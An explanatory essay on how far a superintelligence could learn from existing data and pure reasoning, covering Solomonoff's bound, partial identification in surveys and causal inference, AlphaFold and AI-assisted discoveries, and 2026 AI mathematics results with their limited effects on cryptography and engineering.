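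The limits often rule out an exact version of a goal but still allow a useful one, as with simulating a brain. No mind could recover the exact genes of an extinct animal if every trace of them were gone, but a superintelligence might be able to breed or design another animal that filled the same role in a forest.

The halting problem doesn't rule out a treatment for ageing, because the treatment only has to work in human bodies, not in every possible organism. The search for a treatment might be enormous, but nobody has shown that it is a worst case, and a treatment that added 50 healthy years would be valuable even if it wasn't the best possible one. Chaos prevents anyone from predicting what each molecule in a body will do over 50 years, but surgeons and antibiotics save people without such predictions, and a body keeps its temperature steady by constantly correcting it.

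Physics doesn't make ageing inevitable either. Disorder always increases in a closed system, but a living body isn't closed, because it takes in food and gives off heat and waste. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, and some hydras, small freshwater animals related to jellyfish, show no measurable ageing in the laboratory.

This doesn't show that anyone could halt ageing in people. A hydra constantly replaces almost all its cells, but a person couldn't replace the brain cells that store her memories. Whether a treatment is possible depends on what damage causes human ageing and whether doctors could repair it without causing something worse, such as cancer. To work that out, a superintelligence would need data about human bodies as well as the laws of logic and physics.

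## How much can be learned from existing data without new experiments?

A superintelligence might already have much of the data it needs, if a good enough reasoner could learn far more than we do from existing measurements. How much it could learn depends partly on how efficiently any mind can use data, and partly on whether the data contain the answer.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for extreme efficiency in learning from data in his parable *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second. People treat the changes as a binary message of about 4.2 million bits, which takes seven weeks to arrive. They notice that it nearly repeats itself every 16,384 bits, as a picture sent row by row would. After years of work, their best guess is that it shows objects in five-dimensional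 space. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, and by the fifth, people can predict the next one almost exactly.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple by webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

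Detecting an acceleration takes at least three frames. If they are a tenth of a second apart and the apple starts from rest, it falls 4.9 centimetres in the first interval and 14.7 in the second, and the difference comes from gravity. But any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the reasoner would need a fourth frame to check that the acceleration was constant.

A computational physicist who writes online as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that a reasoner that had seen only two apples falling side by side would have little reason to believe Newton's theory that all masses attract each other. The apples don't visibly approach each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder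 than their attraction does. To explain the fall by this attraction, the reasoner would have to assume an unseen object about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

Distinguishing Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers did it by measuring a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and the bending of starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree as it passes the Sun. titotal also warns that the article's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that used neither theory.

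The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein started from the idea that a person in a closed room can't distinguish steady acceleration from gravity. A commenter on the article also questions whether Newton's theory is simpler. Einstein's central equation fits on one short line. It is much harder to solve than Newton's, but a preference for simplicity concerns how short a theory is to state, not how easy it is to calculate with.

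In probability theory, an observation multiplies the odds between two theories by the observation's probability under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict three frames of the apple so similar that a webcam couldn't detect the difference, so this ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Yudkowsky may be right that an ideal reasoner would have general relativity in mind, because it could reach the equations through mathematics. But the frames would give it no reason to prefer those equations to Newton's, and it would need one before it could safely rely on them to correct the clocks on a navigation satellite. On titotal's view, an AI would still have needed our experiments, but it could have got from them to our physics far faster than we did.

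### Solomonoff's bound

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data, but says it is far higher than people imagine. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty bits could therefore be enough to pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones, and a single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels contains about 7.4 million bits. But most of those bits are repetitive or irrelevant. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly more than a toy camera does.

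The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proved a more exact result in 1978. His ideal predictor sees a sequence of binary digits one at a time, and before each digit it states the probability that the digit will be 1. Like AIXI, it considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. Suppose that the digits come from a process with a Kolmogorov complexity of K bits. After each prediction, take the difference between the predictor's probability and the one that somebody who knew the process would have given, and square it. Over the whole infinite sequence, the expected total of these squares is at most

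(ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 × K

The bound holds because the true process is one of the predictor's starting hypotheses, with a weight of 2^(−K). The predictor therefore gives every sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true process gives it. On average, each inaccurate prediction lowers the predictor's probability for the sequence relative to the true process's, but the total reduction can't exceed K halvings. By a standard inequality, each halving corresponds to at most 0.35 of squared error.

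If the process has a complexity of 1,000 bits, about the length of 125 characters of text, the total expected squared error is at most 347. A probability that is wrong by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of errors that large is at most about 35,000, however much data the predictor receives. Uncompressed webcam video delivers 35,000 bits in less than a thousandth of a second.

This guarantee requires the process to have computable probabilities. The predictor itself is not computable, so any real system will do worse, by an amount that the theorem doesn't specify. K also covers much more than the laws of physics, including whatever is needed to specify this particular webcam in this particular room, and its value depends on the choice of reference machine.

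The theorem also allows the errors to come late, because it limits only their total. A short program can print a trillion zeros and then switch to ones forever. After the first few billion zeros, the predictor would assign a very high probability to another zero, and it would be badly wrong at the switch. Someone who relied on the predictor to warn of an unprecedented event, such as the collapse of a currency that had always been stable, might get no warning.

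Finally, the bound applies only to predictions of the next digit of the same sequence. Two theories may predict identical video but disagree about what is behind the camera, or about what would happen if somebody cut down the tree. The predictor can satisfy the bound without learning which theory is true.

### When a fifth of the answers are missing

Economists call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the available kind, together with their assumptions, would determine its value. Dominitz and Manski argue that superintelligence will face many questions whose answers are not identified, and that more of the same data won't help.

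Suppose researchers ask a random sample of a country's adults a yes-or-no question. A fifth don't answer, and half of the rest say yes, so the known yes answers make up 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent, of the sample. The true share is 40 per cent if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, and 60 per cent if they would all have said yes. The width of this range always equals the fraction of answers that are missing, so a larger sample with the same fraction missing doesn't narrow it, and narrowing it without those answers requires an assumption about what they would have been.

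| Assumption about the people who didn't answer | Possible share of yes |
|---|---|
| None | 40 to 60 per cent |
| Their share of yes is within 10 points of the others' | 48 to 52 per cent |
| Their share of yes is the same as the others' | 50 per cent |

In real surveys the gap can be enormous. In an American election poll from May 2024, fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted responded, and 54.4 per cent of those who did supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Pollsters report a single figure because they assume that these people resemble those who responded, at least within groups of similar age, education and so on.

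Thinking harder about the same answers can't narrow the range, because every value in it fits them equally well. An ideal reasoner like Solomonoff's would still favor some values over others, because the simplest hypothesis is that the missing people are like the rest. Dominitz and Manski warn that this assumption is attractive because it is simple, but that simplicity doesn't make it credible. For instance, people often stay out of work because they are offered low wages, so the average wage of those with jobs overstates what the others could earn. The reasoner might guess correctly, but if it guessed wrong, no number of extra responses would correct it.

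A different kind of data could help fill gaps in a survey. Tax records can reveal the incomes of people who refuse to state them, and pollsters could visit a sample of those who didn't respond. The limit applies to a particular collection of data, so a superintelligence that could combine many sets of records might fill gaps that look impossible to fill from one survey.

Dominitz and Manski doubt that the current type of AI will be better than people at finding credible assumptions, though they don't rule out that a different form of AI could find an approach nobody can yet imagine. They found that published machine-learning methods mostly fill gaps with invented values, on the assumption that the missing data resemble the rest, and they found none that reported a range instead. This is good evidence of what engineers usually do, but weaker evidence of what a model could do if asked to work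 out why the answers were missing.

### Causes and correlations

Working out what causes what involves the same problem, because a patient either takes a drug or doesn't, and nobody can observe both outcomes. Suppose half the patients in a hospital's records took a certain drug. Of those who took it, 70 per cent recovered, compared with 50 per cent of the others.

If everyone had taken the drug, at least 35 per cent would have recovered, since that many took it and did. The rate could have been as high as 85 per cent, if everyone who went without the drug would have recovered with it. By the same reasoning, if nobody had taken it, between 25 and 75 per cent would have recovered. The drug could therefore lower the recovery rate by as much as 40 percentage points or raise it by as much as 60. The records don't show whether it helps, because doctors may have given it to the healthier patients.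 More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range.

A randomised trial solves this by letting a coin toss decide who gets the drug. In a large trial, the two groups would have done about equally well without the drug, so if the recovery rates are again 70 and 50 per cent, the drug adds about 20 percentage points. Dominitz and Manski point out that real trials fall short of this because some patients drop out or don't take what they were given. But the coin toss still provides information that the hospital's records lack.

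Existing records sometimes contain accidental experiments. The Korean army's Go players provided one because they had no access to the new software. Medical researchers use another when they treat the genes people inherit as if they were assigned at random, although Dominitz and Manski worry that some of these studies include genetic markers that don't meet the necessary conditions. A superintelligence could search the world's records for thousands of accidental experiments that nobody has noticed, but it would still have to justify treating each one as close enough to random.

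### Swanson, AlphaFold and the AI co-scientist

Near the end of *That Alien Message*, the humans get access to a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments in them than the aliens did. This is a more realistic picture of what a superintelligence might do than the webcam example, since people have already published the results of millions of experiments.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that a person could make a medical discovery by connecting findings from separate papers. In Raynaud's disease, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow until the skin turns white. One set of papers reported that patients had unusually thick blood and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped together easily. Another set reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky.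 The two sets rarely cited each other, and Swanson found no paper that had put them together. He proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

In a controlled trial of 32 patients published in 1989, fish oil delayed attacks in people with the ordinary form of the disease, but not in people whose attacks were a symptom of another illness. The link had been found entirely by reading and reasoning about facts that laboratories and clinics had already established, but only the trial could show which patients would benefit.

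Swanson had to read the papers himself. The medical database PubMed now lists roughly 40 million papers, which make about 800 trillion possible pairs. Nearly all of those pairs would be worthless, but a machine that had read every paper could search for the useful ones.

AlphaFold is a leading example of learning from existing measurements. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures, which laboratories had worked out over five decades with X-rays, magnetic fields and electron microscopes. It also compares the sequences of related proteins. If a change at one point in the sequence usually comes with a change at another, the two points probably touch when the protein folds. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, over a thousand for each structure it learned from.

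Laboratory measurements also showed that AlphaFold worked. In a 2020 contest, the organisers used proteins whose structures researchers had determined but not yet published, and AlphaFold's predictions were often about as accurate as the measurements. The physics that governs folding was already known, but for decades attempts to calculate shapes from physics alone had succeeded mostly with small proteins. AlphaFold succeeded by generalising from a large stock of measured examples. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine would need only the laws of nature and very little data, although a superintelligence might be much better at the calculation.

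Google's AI co-scientist works more like Swanson, drawing hypotheses from published research. Several copies of a language model propose hypotheses, criticise one another's and rank them in a tournament. Genewein and colleagues list this method among recent feats of AI. In 2025 its developers used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Specialists chose some of its suggestions for testing, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish at doses that doctors could realistically give. In a separate Stanford University study of liver scarring, the system suggested a type of cancer drug, and one drug of that type, vorinostat, reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue.

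Here the reasoning was used to pick a few promising candidates from more than a thousand approved drugs. Earlier laboratory work had established what those drugs do in the body, and clinical trials which doses people can tolerate. New tests in cells were needed to separate the good suggestions from the bad ones. These tests don't show that the drugs would help patients, because many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in people.

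### The enzyme dispute of September 2026

In all these cases it is fairly easy to separate the machine's or the reader's contribution from that of the laboratories. It is harder to do so for a discovery Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its model made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

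The scientists told Claude to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of Claude searched a huge genetic database for 21 hours. They collected data on more than 200,000 possible enzymes, picked out about 3,500 and reduced these to about 20, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*. One copy noticed a stretch of DNA that repeated at regular intervals beside the gene for one of these enzymes, in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude spotted the repeats by examining the DNA sequence directly.

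The evidence that the repeats do anything comes from laboratory work. In 2022, other researchers published measurements of the RNA in bacteria infected with one of these viruses. Anthropic's team reanalyzed those measurements and found many short pieces of RNA from the repeats. They then put the repeats into *E. coli* and found short pieces again. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses the RNA, or that the system can edit genes.

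The history of CRISPR suggests how much might be learned by searching existing data. Japanese researchers found the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR in 1987. In 2005 three groups used computers to search DNA databases and found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that CRISPR was a defence against them. Researchers confirmed this in an experiment published in 2007. They added pieces of viral DNA to bacteria, and the bacteria became resistant to the virus.

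A few days after Anthropic's announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and other material with Claude through a private account. He says information about his work may have got into the model's training, but he thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests. He told CNN that he can't show that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

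Some of the discovery was public before either group announced it. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper had described an enzyme of this kind in one virus, along with the region next to it. Claude then recognised the repeats in that region, connected them with a neighbouring gene and proposed that the three parts form a family of systems.

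Records of Claude's work are good evidence that it noticed the pattern in the data it was examining, but they can't rule out that something in its training made it more likely to consider the pattern important. Part of what looked like reasoning may have come from another group's unpublished research, as in Mestre's first explanation, or from the judgement of Anthropic's biologists, as in his second. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told CNN that AI is better at finding needles in haystacks than at imaginative breakthroughs. He also noted on his laboratory's website that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

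In Anthropic's next discovery, it is easier to separate what came from existing data from what required experiments. Vaults are hollow, barrel-shaped particles in the cells of animals and some other organisms. Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used Claude to search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein, and found some in 29 major groups of bacteria and in viruses that infect bacteria. The search alone could not show which of these relatives would form particles like vaults. The researchers then put the genes for a selection of candidates into *E. coli*. Fifteen yielded protein that they could purify, and by the company's account seven of those formed such particles.

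Edward Marcotte, a biochemist at the University of Texas, said that earlier work had already suggested that bacteria have such proteins, and that the real advance was proving in the laboratory that they form particles. Other experts have not yet reviewed the result, and it doesn't show what vaults are for. Researchers have proposed about a dozen functions for vaults since their discovery in 1986 but have confirmed none.

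## What has machine mathematics achieved, and what has it changed outside mathematics?

A proof needs no laboratory test, unlike Claude's candidate vault proteins. Whether a statement follows from the axioms doesn't depend on the outside world, so a machine that can only reason should get further in mathematics than in any other subject. In 2026, AI systems apparently settled several questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades or longer. The effects outside mathematics have been small so far.

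### How a machine finds and checks a proof

Many systems combine a language model that proposes the next step of a proof, a search program that chooses which proposals to follow up, and a proof assistant, such as Lean, that checks the proposed steps.

Suppose the task is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The model might begin with the case where n is even. Then n² is also even, and the sum of two even numbers is even. Lean accepts this but lists a remaining goal, the case where n is odd. The search might then try induction instead, which means proving the statement for 0 and then proving that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Lean replaces the original goal with these two smaller ones. The first is easy, because 0² + 0 is 0. For the second, the model proposes rewriting (n + 1)² + (n + 1) as (n² + n) + 2(n + 1). The first part is even by assumption and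 the second is twice a whole number, so no goals remain. If the model had written 2n + 1 instead of 2(n + 1), Lean would have rejected the step and the search would have gone back to try something else.

The model helps mainly by keeping the search small. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step has ten plausible options, there are 10^20 possible sequences. If the model can reliably narrow the options to two at each step, only about a million remain.

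Other systems write the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language, then translate it into Lean. According to Scientific American, a prompt behind one successful OpenAI proof included an instruction to divide the work among up to 64 agents. Agents that communicate with one another produce fewer false proofs and invented references.

Writing a formal proof was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). People made it manageable by drawing up a blueprint, a map of all the statements in a proof and how they depend on one another. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that volunteers with a few free hours at the weekend each took one statement from the blueprint for the prime number theorem. AI agents can divide up a proof in the same way, and they can work on it at any time.

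A file that Lean accepts may still not prove the claimed result. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that the file may assume extra axioms or contain the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap in the proof. Software can find both, but a person has to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the conjecture in the title, because Lean gives no error message if they differ.

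### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it was released in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI had found errors in many of the original FrontierMath problems, but corrections can't explain most of the rise.

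The first big claim that AI had solved open problems, rather than test questions with known answers, was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing these problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, and OpenAI's researchers withdrew the claim. By May 2026 a system that combined a language model with Lean had actually solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026).

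In July came a result that anyone can partly check by hand. A polynomial map takes a point (x, y, z) and uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication to produce another point. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to the nineteenth century, held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a map that breaks the rule. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reprints its three coordinates:

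(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send (0, 2, 0) back to both points. At the first point, xy is −1, so 1 + xy is zero and most of the terms vanish.

A counterexample can be short, but Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, told Fortune (2026) that month that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. His assessment was out of date within months.

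### The Navier–Stokes result and the prize problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, included them among its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B hold that a three-dimensional fluid that starts smoothly, with no outside force, stays smooth forever. C and D hold that a smooth flow can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. (A and C concern endless space, and B and D a pattern that repeats.)

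On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest, and the force produces a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster, so that its speed grows without limit in a finite time while the total energy stays finite. The hard part was keeping the force smooth. It is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force it needs, but that force normally becomes infinite too. The proof uses a flow in which the enormous terms in the equations cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

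The proof therefore answers the prize problem as Clay wrote it. It doesn't contradict A or B, since a fluid that nobody pushes might still stay smooth forever, and many people would regard this unforced case as the more natural question. On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper claiming that even an unforced fluid can break down. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* points out that the two mathematicians didn't release a file of numerical data needed for a key step, so nobody else can fully check the claim yet.

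OpenAI's group of about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the forced proof, and GPT-6 Astra took 17 more to put it into Lean. The company gave the agents some guidance by assigning groups different versions of the problem, showing them an earlier result on a related set of equations, and passing useful ideas from one group to another. In a dispute over credit rather than the proof's correctness, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had also drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen their work, and later said that an investigation had ruled out any influence through training.

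### 722 manuscripts

A month later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. This may matter more for the future of mathematics than the Navier–Stokes proof, because three hours of computing is little enough to repeat for thousands of problems.

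The quality is harder to judge. OpenAI has put many, but not all, of the proofs into Lean, and few mathematicians have time to read hundreds of papers outside their own field. More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already signed an open letter complaining about the rush. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* also quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that one of the new results, related to the Riemann hypothesis, would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal".

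### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns satisfiability, the party-invitation problem, when each condition has three parts. It holds that, in the worst case, adding some fixed number of choices always doubles the time needed, however long the list already is. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm for which this number keeps growing as the list gets longer. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that their models had both reached nearly identical proofs on 16 October.

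Both companies say that Lean confirmed their proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than its paper, which would still refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, agreed to help organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, a long-standing sceptic. They wrote that their participation should not count as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

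If the proofs are right, they do considerable damage within computer science. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers assumed the hypothesis, and Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his own might become irrelevant or need another look (NDTV, *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*). Impagliazzo told AFP that outside the field there will be "no immediate consequences for almost all people" (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

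An algorithm that is faster on long enough lists can still be slower on every list that anyone has. Suppose an old method takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(100√n). The new method is faster only when n is above 10,000, where both take more than 2^10,000 steps, too many for any computer to finish. Majdoddin calculated a far larger crossover for algorithms of Anthropic's type, at about 2^6000 variables.

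### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A standard formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, amounts to the claim that such errors always stay about as small as possible. If it is true, the error at a million can't be more than about 550.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. A day later, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the programs they used, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed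 that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

The remaining risk was that the Lean statement might not correctly express the Riemann hypothesis. But Mathlib already contained a formal version, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. He also proved a generalised version, but only for one family of related functions.

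Machines have checked at least some of the year's major proofs, but no person has yet read the whole Riemann proof. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) says that none of the major proofs has been verified, which is wrong about the machine checks. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided whether to award the prize. The rules require publication, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

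| Claim of 2026 | Machine check | Review by people |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture is false (July) | Yes | Several mathematicians have confirmed it |
| Forced Navier–Stokes breakdown (September) | Yes | Clay says the problem has "apparently been settled" and is reviewing it without hurry |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | Many of them | Incomplete |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (October) | Yes, according to both companies | Independent review announced in October |
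| Riemann hypothesis is true (November) | Yes, with several independent checkers | Statement confirmed, but nobody has read the full proof |
| Unforced Navier–Stokes breakdown (November) | Not possible in full without the missing data | Not possible in full without the missing data |

### Faster algorithms

A theorem can give its owner power by leading to a better algorithm. Genewein and colleagues mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has improved algorithms for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and a circuit for Google's chips. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. The test checks correctness, as Lean does for proofs, but it also measures speed or resource use.

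The ordinary way to multiply two four-by-four grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 if the entries are complex numbers. That saved 2 per cent of the multiplications and was the first improvement for that case in 56 years. Most software doesn't use methods of this type, because the extra additions and data movement often take longer than the multiplications they save.

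AlphaEvolve's less elegant work saved more money. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces, which made that step 23 per cent faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a planned chip, though other design software would have removed them later.

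Better algorithms multiply the resources their owner already has. A saving of 1 per cent is worth a great deal to a company that spends billions on computers, so the same discovery would give Google more power than it would give a clever program running on a rented server.

### What would fast factoring break?

Cryptography is the field where pure reasoning could do the most harm in the least time. RSA, a widely used encryption method, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. In a toy version, the owner of a key multiplies two secret primes, 3 and 11, and publishes the product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the owner the number 4, somebody calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The owner raises 31 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. The secret exponent 7 works because the product of the two exponents,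 3 × 7 = 21, is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, so anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 7.

Real keys typically use a product that is 2,048 binary digits long, or about 617 decimal digits. A fast method of factoring such numbers would let attackers read protected traffic and forge digital signatures. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* lists online banking, website certificates and software updates among the things at risk. The risk to updates might be the worst, because a computer that accepts a forged update will install whatever the attacker has written. The method wouldn't automatically break encryption based on other problems, such as the elliptic curves that many websites and messaging apps use.

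A method that would do this has existed since 1994, but it needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has built. In September an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, used Claude to help factor an 896-bit number on ordinary computers, which took about ten days on thousands of chips. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), Claude helped to coordinate the computing and didn't find a new algorithm. By the usual formula for the best known method on ordinary computers, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work, or roughly a billion years on the same chips.

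The Riemann proof doesn't help anyone find which two primes were multiplied together, because it concerns how many primes there are below a given number. In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg says the proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography.

In late November a rumour nevertheless spread that an AI company had broken RSA. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories had important unpublished results on codebreaking, and Elon Musk said he had heard the RSA rumour from several people. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers, none of them about RSA. The main one describes a quantum-computer attack on problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the newer standards meant to replace RSA before large quantum computers arrive. Both standards rely on the difficulty of certain problems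 about lattices, which are regular arrangements of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions.

This attack has the same weakness as the new satisfiability algorithms, in that it beats older attacks only on keys far larger than anyone uses. Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it is "dramatically slower" at ordinary sizes. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports an estimate by a group of outside cryptographers that even 2^1000 quantum operations wouldn't be enough to break the smallest versions of the standards. By comparison, Lloyd's estimate of all the computing the universe could have done so far is about 2^400 operations.

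The same outside group expects someone to improve the attack soon. Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in this family of lattice problems. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports the group's advice to combine methods that depend on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them.

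### Engineering design

Engineers have used the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft for decades without knowing whether the solutions always stay smooth. They divide the air around a wing into millions of small cells, calculate an approximate flow, and compare it with wind-tunnel measurements. OpenAI's proof involves a specially constructed force, and speeds at which the equations no longer describe any real fluid, so wing designers have no reason to change their methods.

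Some theorems change what engineers build. Between 2004 and 2006, a small group of mathematicians, including Terence Tao and David Donoho, proved that a computer can reconstruct many images from far fewer measurements than engineers had thought necessary, provided the images have a simple enough structure. MRI scanners take measurements slowly while the patient lies still, so taking fewer shortens the scan. American regulators cleared the first commercial scanner software based on the idea in 2017. Before that, researchers adapted the method to real scanners, radiologists compared the images with ordinary ones, and manufacturers paid for the development. A superintelligence might have found the theorem in an afternoon, but hospitals would still have wanted to check the images before relying on them.

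### Enigma

The best-known case of mathematics changing events is the breaking of Enigma, the machine the German armed forces used to encrypt messages before and during the Second World War. Its three rotors scrambled each letter, and a plugboard swapped pairs of letters. In the early 1930s there were 105,456 ways to order and position the rotors and about 100 billion ways to connect the plugboard, so a codebreaker trying every combination would have had to test about 10^16.

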